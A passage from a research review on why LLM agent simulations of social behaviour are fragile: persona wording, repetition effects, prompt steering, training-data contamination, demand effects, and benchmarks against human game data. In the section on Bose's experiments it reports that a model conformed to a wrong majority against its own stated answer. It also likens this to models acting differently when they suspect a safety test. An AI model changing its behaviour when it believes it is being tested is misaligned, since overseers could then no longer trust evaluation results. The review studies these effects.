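*The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Michailidis and Santos, 2026) varied what personas contained in a simulated Twitter-like network of 500 agents on GPT-4o mini, with ten runs for each version. The personas came from answers to a US election survey. One agent, for example, was a data analyst from California and a strong Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, loved scientists and hated Donald Trump. Agents saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from an algorithm that favored the other party. After reposting a post, an agent saw the author's public biography and decided whether to follow that author.

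The researchers first removed the lists of loves and hates, then the party as well, and finally the vote too. Removing these statements only from the public biographies made no significant difference. When the researchers also removed them from the agents' own personas, ties between Democrats and Republicans became significantly more common, and partisan agents gained less of an advantage in reposts. The agents still had a liberal or conservative outlook and the same political concerns.

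Adding accurate facts to the agents' personas made the simulation less accurate. According to Michailidis and Santos, agents with full personas formed almost no ties across party lines, whereas a 2016 study of real Twitter users put the share of such ties at 20% to 33%. Someone who hates a politician may still follow that politician's supporters because they are funny, or because they went to school together. Michailidis and Santos believe that the model treats each statement in a persona as an instruction. The wording may add to this effect, because the software turned a survey rating above 90 out of 100 into "You love".

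Deleting facts about the people the agents represent until the number of ties looks right would be a poor remedy. The agents would resemble people in that one respect only because they had less information about them, and the match might well disappear under a different feed.

### Repetition has different effects on different models

People tend to rate a claim as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A simulation of misinformation needs agents that respond to repetition in the same way. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested this on four small models. An agent scrolled through five feeds of four posts, one of which appeared in every feed, then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The study collected 336,000 ratings, covering importance, interest and sentiment as well as truth, because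 repetition might raise every rating.

| Model | Effect of repetition on truth rating | Effect on importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Gemma was the only model on which repetition raised truth ratings by a large amount and all other ratings by less. On Qwen, repetition raised importance ratings even more than truth ratings, which suggests that familiar claims scored higher in general. A platform that used a simulation to test whether hiding repeated rumors would reduce belief in them could find that it would with Qwen but not with GPT-5-nano.

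Bouleimen and colleagues suggest Gemma for simulations of misinformation because the pattern in its ratings resembles the one known from people. They did not have people scroll through the same feeds, so it is unclear whether people's ratings would also rise by nearly one point. The other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the claim itself did, so an effect measured in one feed may not carry over to another.

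### Obstacles to repeating a simulation

Bouleimen and colleagues knew of only one earlier test of the illusory truth effect in a language model, which found a human-like result on text-davinci-003. OpenAI has since retired that model, so nobody can rerun the test to see whether the model or the procedure explains why the two studies' results differ. A model can also be retired while a replication is under way. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), a replication in software engineering, had to finish all its runs on one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before that version's retirement date, which fell during the project.

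A model can also change while it remains available. Zhao and colleagues point out that companies update commercial models, or their hidden instructions, without announcing it. Agents may then behave differently in March than in January even though the researcher's program is the same. Downloading an open model and running it locally avoids this problem, but not every social scientist has the hardware or the skills.

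Sampling settings are another obstacle. Suppose an agent has two options and chooses the first with probability *p* at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T*, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

If one layout gives *p* = 0.55 and another *p* = 0.45 at a temperature of 1, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 14 at a temperature of 0.7 and 32 at 0.3, which Ye and colleagues used. A low temperature can thus enlarge the effect of a layout before the agents interact. Temperature doesn't always matter. Bouleimen and colleagues got nearly the same ratings at 0.1 and 1, as one would expect if the models gave almost all the probability to a single rating. They couldn't vary the temperature of GPT-5-nano, which is fixed at 1.

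Published descriptions of simulations often leave out details needed to replicate them. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) examined 28 simulations and found that in 77% of cases a reader would have to guess details of how the software builds prompts and interprets answers. None of the 28 papers fully described its main call to the model.

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt a simulation in which 24 agents meet in pairs and choose between two letters. Agents gain 100 points for matching and lose 50 for failing to match, so the group eventually settles on one letter. In the original paper, the model predicts, as an outside observer, what a player will choose. Downes and colleagues also tested a prompt that addresses the model as the player, which a replicator might write after missing this detail and still believe to be a faithful copy. All 20 runs with this prompt settled on the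 same letter, compared with seven of 20 with the original instruction, and the agents reached agreement three times as fast. Six other variations, such as a different format for the agents' memory, made no detectable difference, though 20 runs would reveal only large effects. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original model, so the original result may be less sensitive to wording.

### Deciding which changes to test

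Ye and colleagues propose a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), which sorts changes to a simulation by level. Agent-level changes include the model, the persona, the agent's beliefs and reasoning, and its memory. Interaction-level changes include who acts when, which actions are possible, and how an intervention reaches the agents. System-level changes include the network, the platform's rules, and the size and makeup of the population. A separate list covers ways to restate a prompt, such as changing its layout, using synonyms, or reordering its instructions.

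Nobody can test everything on the list, so Ye and colleagues recommend wider audits for stronger claims. Even a hypothesis needs basic checks, and a claim about mechanism also requires varying the agents, their memory, the interaction rules, the environment and the outcome measure. Claims about what a policy will do need the widest audit, especially in fields such as public health where a mistake could hurt people. Ye and colleagues advise starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim, and testing several models before drawing conclusions about language-model agents in general.

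The audit begins before the first run, when the company's researcher might write down the claim that a chronological feed reduces hostility by at least a fifth and list the variations under which it must hold. If the reduction disappears when personas are formatted as tables, Ye and colleagues would call the claim "implementation-sensitive". If it holds only in networks where most neighbors agree, the claim is "scope-limited", and the researcher can still make it about those networks. A claim that holds under every variation is robust within the range tested. If there are too few runs to tell, the result is inconclusive, so a nonsignificant difference alone doesn't make the claim robust.

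Researchers need to decide which variations in a simulation represent real differences. In their echo-chamber study, Ye and colleagues treat the number of posts in a feed and the frequency of activity only as implementation choices. That seems wrong for most questions about social media, since real platforms differ in both. If a company's result changed with the length of the feed, that could be useful information about its users.

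### People also respond to wording

One objection is that people are sensitive to wording too. Survey researchers have long known that the order of answer options and the choice between "forbid" and "not allow" can shift results, so an agent that never responded to wording would be a poor stand-in for a person.

The objection is right that sensitivity alone is not a defect. To tell whether it is one, researchers have to give people and agents the same change and compare the shifts in direction and size:

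$$\text{error} = (\text{agents}_{\text{new}} - \text{agents}_{\text{old}}) - (\text{people}_{\text{new}} - \text{people}_{\text{old}})$$

The moral description of the Prisoner's Dilemma raised cooperation by 19 points on GPT-5.2 and by 2 on DeepSeek V3.2. If it raised cooperation among people by 20 points, GPT-5.2 would be the better stand-in for them, even though DeepSeek V3.2 was steadier. DeepSeek V3.2 would be better if the increase among people were 3 points. Ye and colleagues had no human players, so their results can't show which model is closer to human behavior.

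In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) took questions from US opinion surveys and changed them in five ways known to shift people's answers, including reversing the order of options and removing the middle one. They also misspelled the questions in three ways that people can usually read past. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on five changes to questions that shift people's answers. No model shifted in the human direction on all five, and some shifted significantly the other way. All nine also reacted to misspellings. Models trained on human preferences tended to respond less to the five changes, and more to the misspellings, than the same models without that training. How well a model reproduced the spread of human opinions didn't predict whether it would respond to wording as people do.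 The study mainly compared the direction of the shifts, because earlier studies of people paid little attention to their size. The models, from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families, are long out of date, so the experiment is now more useful as a design to repeat than as a description of current agents.

The objection hardly applies to the effects of persona layout, because people don't receive their own character as a written document. The closest human test would be to give players the game's instructions as either a paragraph or a list. People might read the list more carefully or find it brusque, but the list would be very unlikely to cut their cooperation from 98% to 23%.

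## When agents recognize the experiment or are told how to behave

A prompt can also distort a result by revealing the experiment's purpose. Suppose the social media company's researcher tells the agents in every prompt that the platform is testing whether a chronological feed makes discussion more civil, and that, like most partisans, they get angry at posts from the other side. Hostility again falls by a third under the chronological feed, but the drop now has several possible explanations that have little to do with how people react to feeds.

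Contamination is possible because the model's training data probably include many published claims that engagement ranking makes people angry, and the agents may be acting out those claims. The agents may also infer which result the researcher hopes for and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect when human participants do it. The third problem is steering, because the prompt includes an instruction to be angry, and a researcher who reports that anger "emerged" is reporting the effect of that instruction.

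Each problem needs its own remedy. Deleting the sentence about anger ends the steering, and hiding the study's purpose makes demand effects less likely. Neither change removes the articles from the training data, so contamination can remain even when the prompt is carefully neutral.

### How a group of agents agrees on a name

Much of the dispute about contamination concerns the naming game, in which players try to settle on a common name without anyone coordinating them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran it with four language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* and later published the results in *Science Advances*. Downes and colleagues rebuilt this simulation with different wording.

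As in the rebuilt version, 24 agents meet in random pairs and gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 otherwise, but the standard game offers ten letters instead of two. The prompt shows an agent both players' choices and the payoffs from its last five rounds, and lists the letters in a new random order each time. It describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and never mentions a larger group. Agents are therefore rewarded for matching their current partner, but not for agreement across the group.

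The groups nonetheless agreed on a single letter. With three of the models, they agreed within about 15 rounds of play for the whole population. They took longer with Llama 2, the oldest model. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

The second finding is that groups of Llama 3.1 agents favored the letter M, although individual agents showed no bias. Given only Q and M and an empty memory, an agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the groups' preference a collective bias.

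Such a bias can arise when agents depart unevenly from a simple rule, which is to keep your letter after a match and take your partner's letter after a mismatch. If every agent follows it, a Q player and an M player who meet swap letters, so a group with 12 of each will always have 12 of each and never agree. In their second round, the Llama 3.1 agents almost always followed this rule, repeating a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switching after a failure 97.3% of the time. By the third round, they followed it less evenly. After two failures in a row, an agent took its last partner's letter 85% of the time if that letter was M, but only 45% of the time if it was Q. This difference pushes the group toward M, and as M spreads, more agents match on it and keep it.

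The third finding is that a committed minority can overturn a convention. After a group had agreed on one letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other, and once there were enough of them, everyone switched. The share needed ranged from 2% of the group on Llama 3 (one agent among 48) to 67%, a majority, on Llama 2. On Llama 3.1, groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. A laboratory experiment with people had put the threshold at about 25%.

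### What the models already knew

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first is that the simulation code contains the traditional naming-game rule that players who match discard all other names. If the software discards the alternatives, agents' repetition of a successful name is trivial.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied that the rule is a standard part of the game. However, their article describes it only for the rule-based version and says that language-model agents choose from the full list every time. The exchange doesn't settle how much the rule contributes, but the rule could explain only why two agents who have matched stay with their letter. Different pairs match on different letters, and the game was designed to study how the whole group then comes to agree.

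The more serious objection is contamination, since scientists have written about coordination games for decades and the models may already contain the answer. Barrie and Törnberg tested this by giving the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asking whether the setup resembled any known theory in social science, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would end for the group as a whole. Most models, including those from the original study, identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many, though fewer, also predicted the final agreement.

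Barrie and Törnberg conclude that two explanations fit the result equally well. The agents may organize themselves as people do, or they may reproduce what they have read about how players behave in such games. They think replacing the letters with strange symbols would not help, because the structure of the game would remain recognizable. They would want a completely new game, which is hard to invent if it also has to represent human behavior worth studying.

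Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models had mistaken a game played in a population for a game between two players. When GPT-4.1 predicted that the game would converge, it described two players settling on a common choice. The researchers then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models answered "one player" every time.

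The advice the models gave would not lead a group to agree. If one pair settles on Q and another on M, and all four agents keep their letters, the group stays divided. The agents must therefore have adapted to new partners. Flint Ashery and colleagues add that an agent following a memorized script would defend an established convention, whereas their agents gave way to committed minorities and sometimes switched even when there was no such minority.

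The reply rebuts the idea that agents know the outcome in advance and work toward it. The agents have no information that a group exists, and nothing in the literature implies that M should beat Q. The thresholds of 2% and 67% are also far from the published human figure. But a weaker form of contamination is still possible. A model may have learned from its training text that a sensible player copies recent partners after a failure. Agents with that habit would give way to a persistent minority, so the takeovers are not evidence against this form of contamination.

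Barrie and Törnberg's test shows that the models contain the relevant knowledge, but not that the agents used it. Their first question prompts the model for a theory. A driver who is asked whether a traffic jam resembles anything in game theory may well name the Prisoner's Dilemma without having thought of it while driving. To show that the knowledge influenced the agents' behavior, a researcher has to change what the agents can recognize, or the payoff for the familiar answer, and see whether their behavior changes.

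In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested agents with altered payoffs and shuffled lists of names. Shuffling the names slowed agreement but did not prevent it. Whether a model said it recognized a game did not predict any of its behavior.

The dispute matters much more for claims about people than for claims about AI agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues say that they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for people. Someone who wants to know how deployed AI agents will coordinate needn't care much whether the agents in the experiment learned to do so from game theory textbooks, since deployed agents will have learned from the same books. But most people have never read those books, so a group of agents that learned from them may agree faster than people would, or for different reasons.

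### When knowing the purpose changes behavior

Experiments on people have this problem too. Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. In psychologist Martin Orne's 1959 study of hypnosis, the effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. But *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mummolo and Peterson, who told the hypothesis to some of more than 12,000 participants and found that this did not alter the treatment effects. A demand effect can occur only if a person notices the experiment's purpose, wants to help and knows how. Language models may meet the second condition more reliably than people do because they are trained to be helpful.

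Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments on language models with and without naming the experiment in the prompt. One was Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant has the easy task of saying which line is as long as another. Before answering, the participant hears several people who secretly work for the experimenter give the same wrong answer. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the model replied.

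The table below gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the textbook versions of four experiments. All effects run from 0 (none) to 1. Conformity is the share of all trials with a wrong majority in which the model's answer follows the group. Framing is how much more often the model chooses a safe option over a gamble when the prompt describes outcomes as gains rather than losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate follows an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand. Sunk cost is the extra willingness to continue a failing project after money has gone into it.

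| Experiment | Not named | Named | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | about 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | about 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | about 0.35 |

Two of the effects were nearly absent unless the prompt named the experiment, while naming it made no difference to the other two. In the conformity experiment, the model often wrote the right answer and then gave the wrong one, writing that it was following the group. A researcher who tested only the named version would have reported that the model conforms more than people do. However, two Llama models conformed in fewer than 1% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment, so the demand effect does not apply to language models in general.

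Bose also replaced the textbook material with invented content, such as strings of symbols instead of lines, which should shrink the effect if a model is reciting a known result. Conformity fell from 83% to 39% on gpt-oss-120B. It fell from 46% to 4% on the larger Llama model, which conformed only when the prompt both named the experiment and gave it an agreeable personality. The models seem to have been recalling the original experiment, although some also found the symbols harder to match. The framing effect instead rose from 0.62 to 0.79, so simple recitation of the textbook figure can't explain it. The model may still have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments treat gains and losses differently.

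The invented content also changed the meaning of the anchoring result. When asked about a made-up quantity, the model returned almost exactly the number in the prompt, with or without the label. That may be reasonable, since the prompt contained no other information. People, by contrast, are swayed by an anchor even when they have some idea of the answer.

These results partly support both sides of the naming-game dispute. Awareness of an experiment can greatly change behavior, much as some models behave differently when they suspect a safety test. But Asch's experiment is among the best known in psychology, and gpt-oss-120B could probably have identified it without the label. If it did, recognition alone had no effect, because the model never conformed until the prompt named the experiment.

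The label may also have worked as an instruction, since announcing a conformity experiment comes close to asking for conformity. Bose proposes mislabeling the experiment, for example by announcing an anchoring study before the line task. If the model then answered correctly, the word "conformity" would have mattered more than a general awareness of being in an experiment. He has not yet run this test, and four of his five completed experiments used only one model. In one of those four, where the model divided points between groups, its refusals varied so much with the label and persona that the remaining answers were hard to compare.

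### An audit of 576 simulations

*The PIMMUR Principles* (September 2026) reported a preregistered audit of how often studies of agent societies guard against these problems. The researchers searched four databases for work published between December 2022 and May 2026, identified 576 studies in 350 papers, and judged each study against the six principles that PIMMUR stands for. The percentages below exclude studies that gave too little information.

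| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to totals supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents retain information across several rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not tell agents to show the behavior under study | 46.7% |
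| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out the hypothesis | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researcher compares results with human data, not only with a theoretical model | 36.1% |

In all, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one principle, and only 14 met all six. The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because some failures are harmless. For instance, a study fails on memory if its agents act only once, but people also play many bargaining games only once, so a faithful simulation of such a game would fail.

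To test for unawareness, the researchers gave each study's prompts to six current models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked them to identify the experiment and the phenomenon it studied. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases. They recognized ultimatum and dictator games, in which players divide a sum of money, about 95% of the time, but simulations of crowd movement only about 8% of the time. A study failed the test if at least three of the six models recognized it.

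This test has the same weakness as Barrie and Törnberg's. Its prompt tells the model to look for a known social experiment, which an agent in a simulation has no reason to do. It also uses models from 2026, while many of the original simulations ran on much older ones. The 65.2% is therefore a poor estimate of how many published results suffered from a demand effect, though it is still a useful warning for anyone planning a new simulation.

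The researchers also report that recognition is rising as models improve. They base this on a comparison with an earlier pilot, which found a rate of 50.8% with models such as GPT-4o. That pilot covered only 39 papers, all of which explicitly compared agents with people, so the increase may come from the newer models, the different studies or both. Running the new models on the original 39 papers would distinguish these explanations.

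To test for steering, six models read each prompt and judged whether it contained instructions that would push agents toward the expected result. On average they flagged 50.6% of prompts. The models disagreed widely, however, with GPT-5.6-Terra flagging 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 27%. The researchers compared the models' verdicts with human ones on 33 simulations, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

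$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The average kappa was 0.49, ranging from 0.24 to 0.61. If humans and models each flagged half of the prompts, chance agreement would be 50%, and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they agreed on about 75%. They would disagree on about one prompt in four, which is too many to rely on the verdict for any single study.

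Some of the disagreement comes from personas. The models often flagged personality traits as steering, while human judges considered them a normal part of simulating a varied population. Whether a trait counts as steering depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a study of how much people in general contribute to a common fund, but it would be necessary in a study of selfish people's behavior. The researchers also exempt studies that ask only how groups of machines behave, because those groups needn't resemble people.

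### Five simulations repeated with new designs

The researchers then repeated five published simulations, first with the original design and then with a revised design that met their principles. They chose studies that had released their code and failed on minimal control or unawareness, so the five are not a random sample of the field.

The clearest case of steering was Liu, Chen and colleagues' simulation of false news. Thirty GPT-3.5 agents talked for 20 rounds, and two of them believed a false story at the start. One sentence in the original prompt told agents that people often show confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits their existing beliefs, and that the agents should do the same. At the end, 56.1% of agents believed the story with this sentence in the prompt and 32.8% without it, a difference of 23.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.5 to 35.1).

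The change is easy to interpret because it was only one sentence. Agents told to be biased had repeated that instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the story. Without it, they asked for independent verification more often, and nearly every group rejected a false scientific claim about hurricanes at the equator within five rounds. A gap of 16.1 points remained when the researchers reworded the rest of the prompt. But they used only six news stories, each run three times, so the size of the difference with other stories is uncertain. A third of the agents still believed the news without being told to be biased.

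The second simulation, by Cisneros-Velarde, concerned social balance, the theory that people avoid relationships in which, say, their two best friends hate each other. Among three people, the relationships are balanced if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or, in a later version of the theory, if all three are enemies. In the original design, each agent read in its prompt who liked whom and had to answer whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. This produced balance in 60.7% of 640 runs, compared with 34.4% in the new design.

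The 26.3-point drop is large but hard to attribute to unawareness. The new agents also had personalities, talked in a group and described their opinions in free text, which software then classified as positive or negative. When the researchers tried the changes separately, the one they associated with unawareness had the largest effect, about 26 points. That change replaced the list of who liked whom with a conversation from which agents had to infer it. This made the theory harder to recognize, but it also removed facts that anyone would need to keep relationships balanced, such as whether two of their friends hate each other.

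The researchers write that balance "vanishes" in the new design, which overstates the result. Each of the three agents has an opinion of the other two, so there are six opinions and 64 possible combinations. If both members of a pair have to agree on whether they are friends, only five of those combinations, or 7.8%, are balanced. The observed rate was 34.4%, more than four times what random opinions would produce. Some agents noticed that two of their friends were enemies and stayed friends with both, as many people do.

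The third simulation, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, was the telephone game, in which a message passes along a chain of 15 agents. The original prompt asked agents to pass the message on as accurately as possible. When the researchers removed those words, the meaning drifted from the original message significantly faster, by an extra 0.011 per step on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. This drift did not differ significantly from the drift among agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). That is weak evidence that the two conditions were alike, because each had only 100 chains and the p-value was close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

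The original instruction also may not have been a flaw. Players of the real telephone game are supposed to repeat what they heard, even though they fail, so the instruction belongs in a simulation of that game but not in a simulation of gossip.

The fourth simulation, by Cho and colleagues, tested the herd effect. An agent on GPT-4o mini answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions and could then change its answers after learning what other agents thought, either from a list in the prompt (the original design) or by talking with them (the new design). The odds that it would switch to the group's answer were 1.54 times as high with the list as after a conversation. For example, if 40% of answers changed after a conversation, about 51% would change with the list.

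The researchers attribute the difference partly to recognition, since a list of unanimous answers resembles a famous experiment. But a list and a conversation also exert different kinds of social pressure, because in a conversation an agent can hear a bad argument and reject it. A list can be as realistic as a conversation, since social media users constantly see how many people liked a post. The company would be wrong to remove those counts from its simulation to make the agents less likely to recognize the experiment.

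The fifth result survived. In a simulation by De Marzo and colleagues, agents join a social network one at a time and choose up to three others to connect with. The original prompt showed how many connections each existing member had, and the network developed a heavy-tailed pattern, in which most members have few connections and a small number have very many. Researchers often describe this with a power law, in which the share of members with *k* connections is proportional to

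$$k^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller α means more members with extremely many connections. In the new design, each newcomer chatted with every member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each and used those impressions to choose friends, without seeing any counts. The estimated α was 1.90 with the original design and 2.13 with the new one, a difference well within the margin of error (95% confidence interval −0.37 to 0.84).

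This is the most encouraging of the five results, although the networks had only 300 members instead of the original 2,500, and estimates of extreme popularity need large networks. The pattern survived the change of design, but it probably arose differently in each version. Newcomers who see the counts can choose members because they are popular, which is the process the original study was meant to demonstrate. Newcomers who see only impressions can't do this, so the original explanation doesn't apply to them. They may all have chosen the same few members because one model wrote all the impressions and favored the same friendly personalities.

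The reproductions support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that collective phenomena "often vanish or reverse". Four results weakened and one survived. The false-news and telephone experiments changed only a few words, so they isolate the effect of an instruction well. The other three changed the task as well as the agents' awareness. All five compare one simulation with another, not with people, so they show that a result depends on the design but not which design is closer to human behavior. Showing that would require human data, according to the audit's own realism principle.

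### The cost of keeping agents unaware

Researchers usually prevent demand effects by hiding the purpose of a study and showing each participant only one condition. With language models this can create a new problem, which *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) illustrates with simulated shoppers on GPT-4. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups alike in everything the researcher doesn't mention. A simulated shopper has no income or neighborhood until the model generates them from the prompt. An agent that sees a drink for $6 instead of $2 may therefore behave as if it were in an expensive hotel. The two groups then differ in more than the price, and the researcher can't tell which difference changed their purchases.

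The same could happen with the company's feeds. An agent that sees only a chronological feed might behave like a user of an older, smaller platform, because such feeds were common there. The researcher can reduce the problem by describing the platform, its size and its users identically in both conditions, without revealing the hypothesis. This works only for details the researcher thinks of.

Researchers can also leave the agents aware of the experiment and measure how much that awareness matters. They could tell one set of agents that the chronological feed should reduce hostility, tell another that it should increase hostility, and tell a third set nothing. If hostility falls by a third in all three sets, the stated hypothesis has little influence. If hostility changes in whichever direction the prompt predicts, the simulation measures the agents' obedience more than the effect of the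 feed. Mummolo and Peterson's experiment suggests that telling people the hypothesis would often have little effect on their responses.

Neither approach deals with contamination. *Large Language Models* (2024), which treats using language models in economics as a statistical estimation problem, argues that the key question is whether the models can simulate behavior in entirely new experiments. To test a model's single answers, researchers can use studies that appeared after its training ended, as Ashokkumar and colleagues did. The problem is harder to avoid with agent societies, because general theories of group behavior in the training data can contaminate even a new experiment.

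The PIMMUR paper suggests using models trained only on historical texts, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data end around 1930 and so can't include descriptions of Asch's experiment or the naming game. Such a model would suit the naming game well, since the game requires little more than letters and scores. It would be less useful to the company, because the model's training data contain nothing about social media.

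## Group experiments with human results to compare against

Economists have run a few group games with people many times, so they know roughly how human groups start, how they change and where they end up. Researchers can check simulations of the same games against that record. Bin Tareaf built SILICA, an open-source program that does this for five kinds of game, and used it for 9,115 runs on twelve open-weight models.

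| Game | Rules | Result among people |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Two players, ten rounds | They cooperate 20% to 50% of the time, and less as the game goes on |
| Public goods | Four players get 20 points a round for ten rounds and decide how much to put in a common pool | Contributions start near 50% and fall to about 15% |
| Bargaining | In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other rejects it | Offers average 40 points, and responders reject 16% of them |
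| 11–20 money request | As described earlier | The most common request is 17 |
| Naming game | 24 players, ten names | Groups always agree, and a committed minority of 21% to 25% can overturn the name |

In the public goods game, every player receives 0.4 points for each point in the pool. A player who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 points, but the group receives 1.6 in total. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 points instead of 20. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

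### What an equivalence test requires

An ordinary significance test can't show that agents match people. Its null hypothesis is that there is no difference, and a small or noisy study may fail to reject this even if a difference exists. The null hypothesis of an equivalence test is that the difference is at least as large as a chosen margin, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller than that.

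Bin Tareaf set the margins before the first run, at 10 percentage points for contributions to the pool and 5 for ultimatum offers. A model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference between its average and the human average lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because there are two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% risk of error.

Suppose a model's ultimatum offers average 44 points, and the interval for its difference from the human average runs from −3 to 11. The interval includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but the model fails because its offers could be 11 points too high. Another model averages 43, with an interval from 2 to 4. It differs significantly from people but passes, because even a 4-point difference is too small to matter.

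Here the test treats the human average as exact, although that average is also an estimate, and it doesn't account for how much individual players differ.

### Groups that start like people and then diverge

Eight of the 11 models with enough data matched people's contributions in the first round of the public goods game, but none did in the last round. Seven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell. It started at 15%, which is about what people contribute at the end, and dropped to zero.

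In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%. No model came within ten percentage points of the human range. A small gap would be weak evidence of a difference, because the human range comes from studies with different designs. One model matched people's ultimatum offers, but none matched the amounts people give away in the dictator game. The closest match to a whole human distribution was in the 11–20 game, where Qwen3-32B's requests would have to change by only about 0.6 points on average to reproduce it.

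Simple rule-based agents sometimes matched human results better than language models did. Bin Tareaf also ran the public goods game with a conditional cooperator, a rule-based agent that contributes more when others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, much as people's do. Another rule-based agent, which learns to repeat choices that had high payoffs, cooperated 42% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, within the human range, but its contributions in the public goods game barely fell. Neither rule is a general model of people, but a researcher who needs a group whose contributions decline can get one without a language model.

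Why don't the language models decline? Suppose each player contributes a fixed amount *a* plus a fraction *b* of what the others contributed on average in the round before. Contributions in the group then move toward

$$\frac{a}{1-b}$$

Two groups can react equally strongly to others and still move in opposite directions. With *b* = 0.6, a group that starts at 10 points falls toward 2.5 if *a* = 1 and rises toward 15 if *a* = 6.

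This may explain a puzzling result in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Teo asked agents on Qwen 2.5 models how much they would contribute if the others contributed a stated amount. For the largest model, *b* was between 0.47 and 0.70, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 found among people who cooperate conditionally. Yet in the ten-round game, average contributions rose slightly at every model size, while people's fell by 0.91 points a round. Teo concludes that the agents don't revise their expectations of others as the game goes on. Alternatively, their fixed amount may be too generous. Either way, agents can react to a single round much as people would, and their group's contributions can still rise over repeated rounds when people's would fall.

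### Punishment that lowers contributions

In a variant of the public goods game, players can give up one point to deduct three from another player. Human groups usually contribute much more when they have this option. In SILICA, the option significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by as much as 53 percentage points.

The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Two models never punished anyone and their contributions didn't change, but each also contributed the same amount every round in the ordinary game, so this doesn't show that punishment caused the falls in the other models. One of the two, Qwen3-8B, contributed everything, so there was nobody to punish.

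Teo found the same reversal. Punishment lowered last-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 points depending on model size, whereas in human experiments it raised them by about 12. One reason may be that three of the six models punished generous players more than stingy ones, but the largest model punished stingy players more, so this can't be the whole explanation. Some human groups also punish generous players, more often in some societies than in others. Among people this can be revenge by free-riders who were punished earlier, but Teo's agents showed almost no sign of retaliation. A housing cooperative that used such agents to test fines for skipping chores might wrongly conclude that fines make people do less.

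### Rewording the rules and changing the content

Bin Tareaf also repeated the games with altered prompts. Presenting the same content differently, such as putting the persona in a table, shifted behavior significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the content, such as using a selfish persona or a shorter memory, did so in 56 of 111.

Most of the sensitivity was therefore to content, as it should be, but some changes in presentation alone had very large effects. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, comparable to the 76-point effect of persona layout that Ye and colleagues found. When the persona was written as a table, no groups running on Phi-3 agreed on a name, whereas 90% had agreed before.

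The other 63 restatements may still have had effects. Bin Tareaf tested them for significance, not equivalence, and most altered versions had only ten runs, so the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

### An ultimatum game in which rejection pays

To test for contamination, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing.

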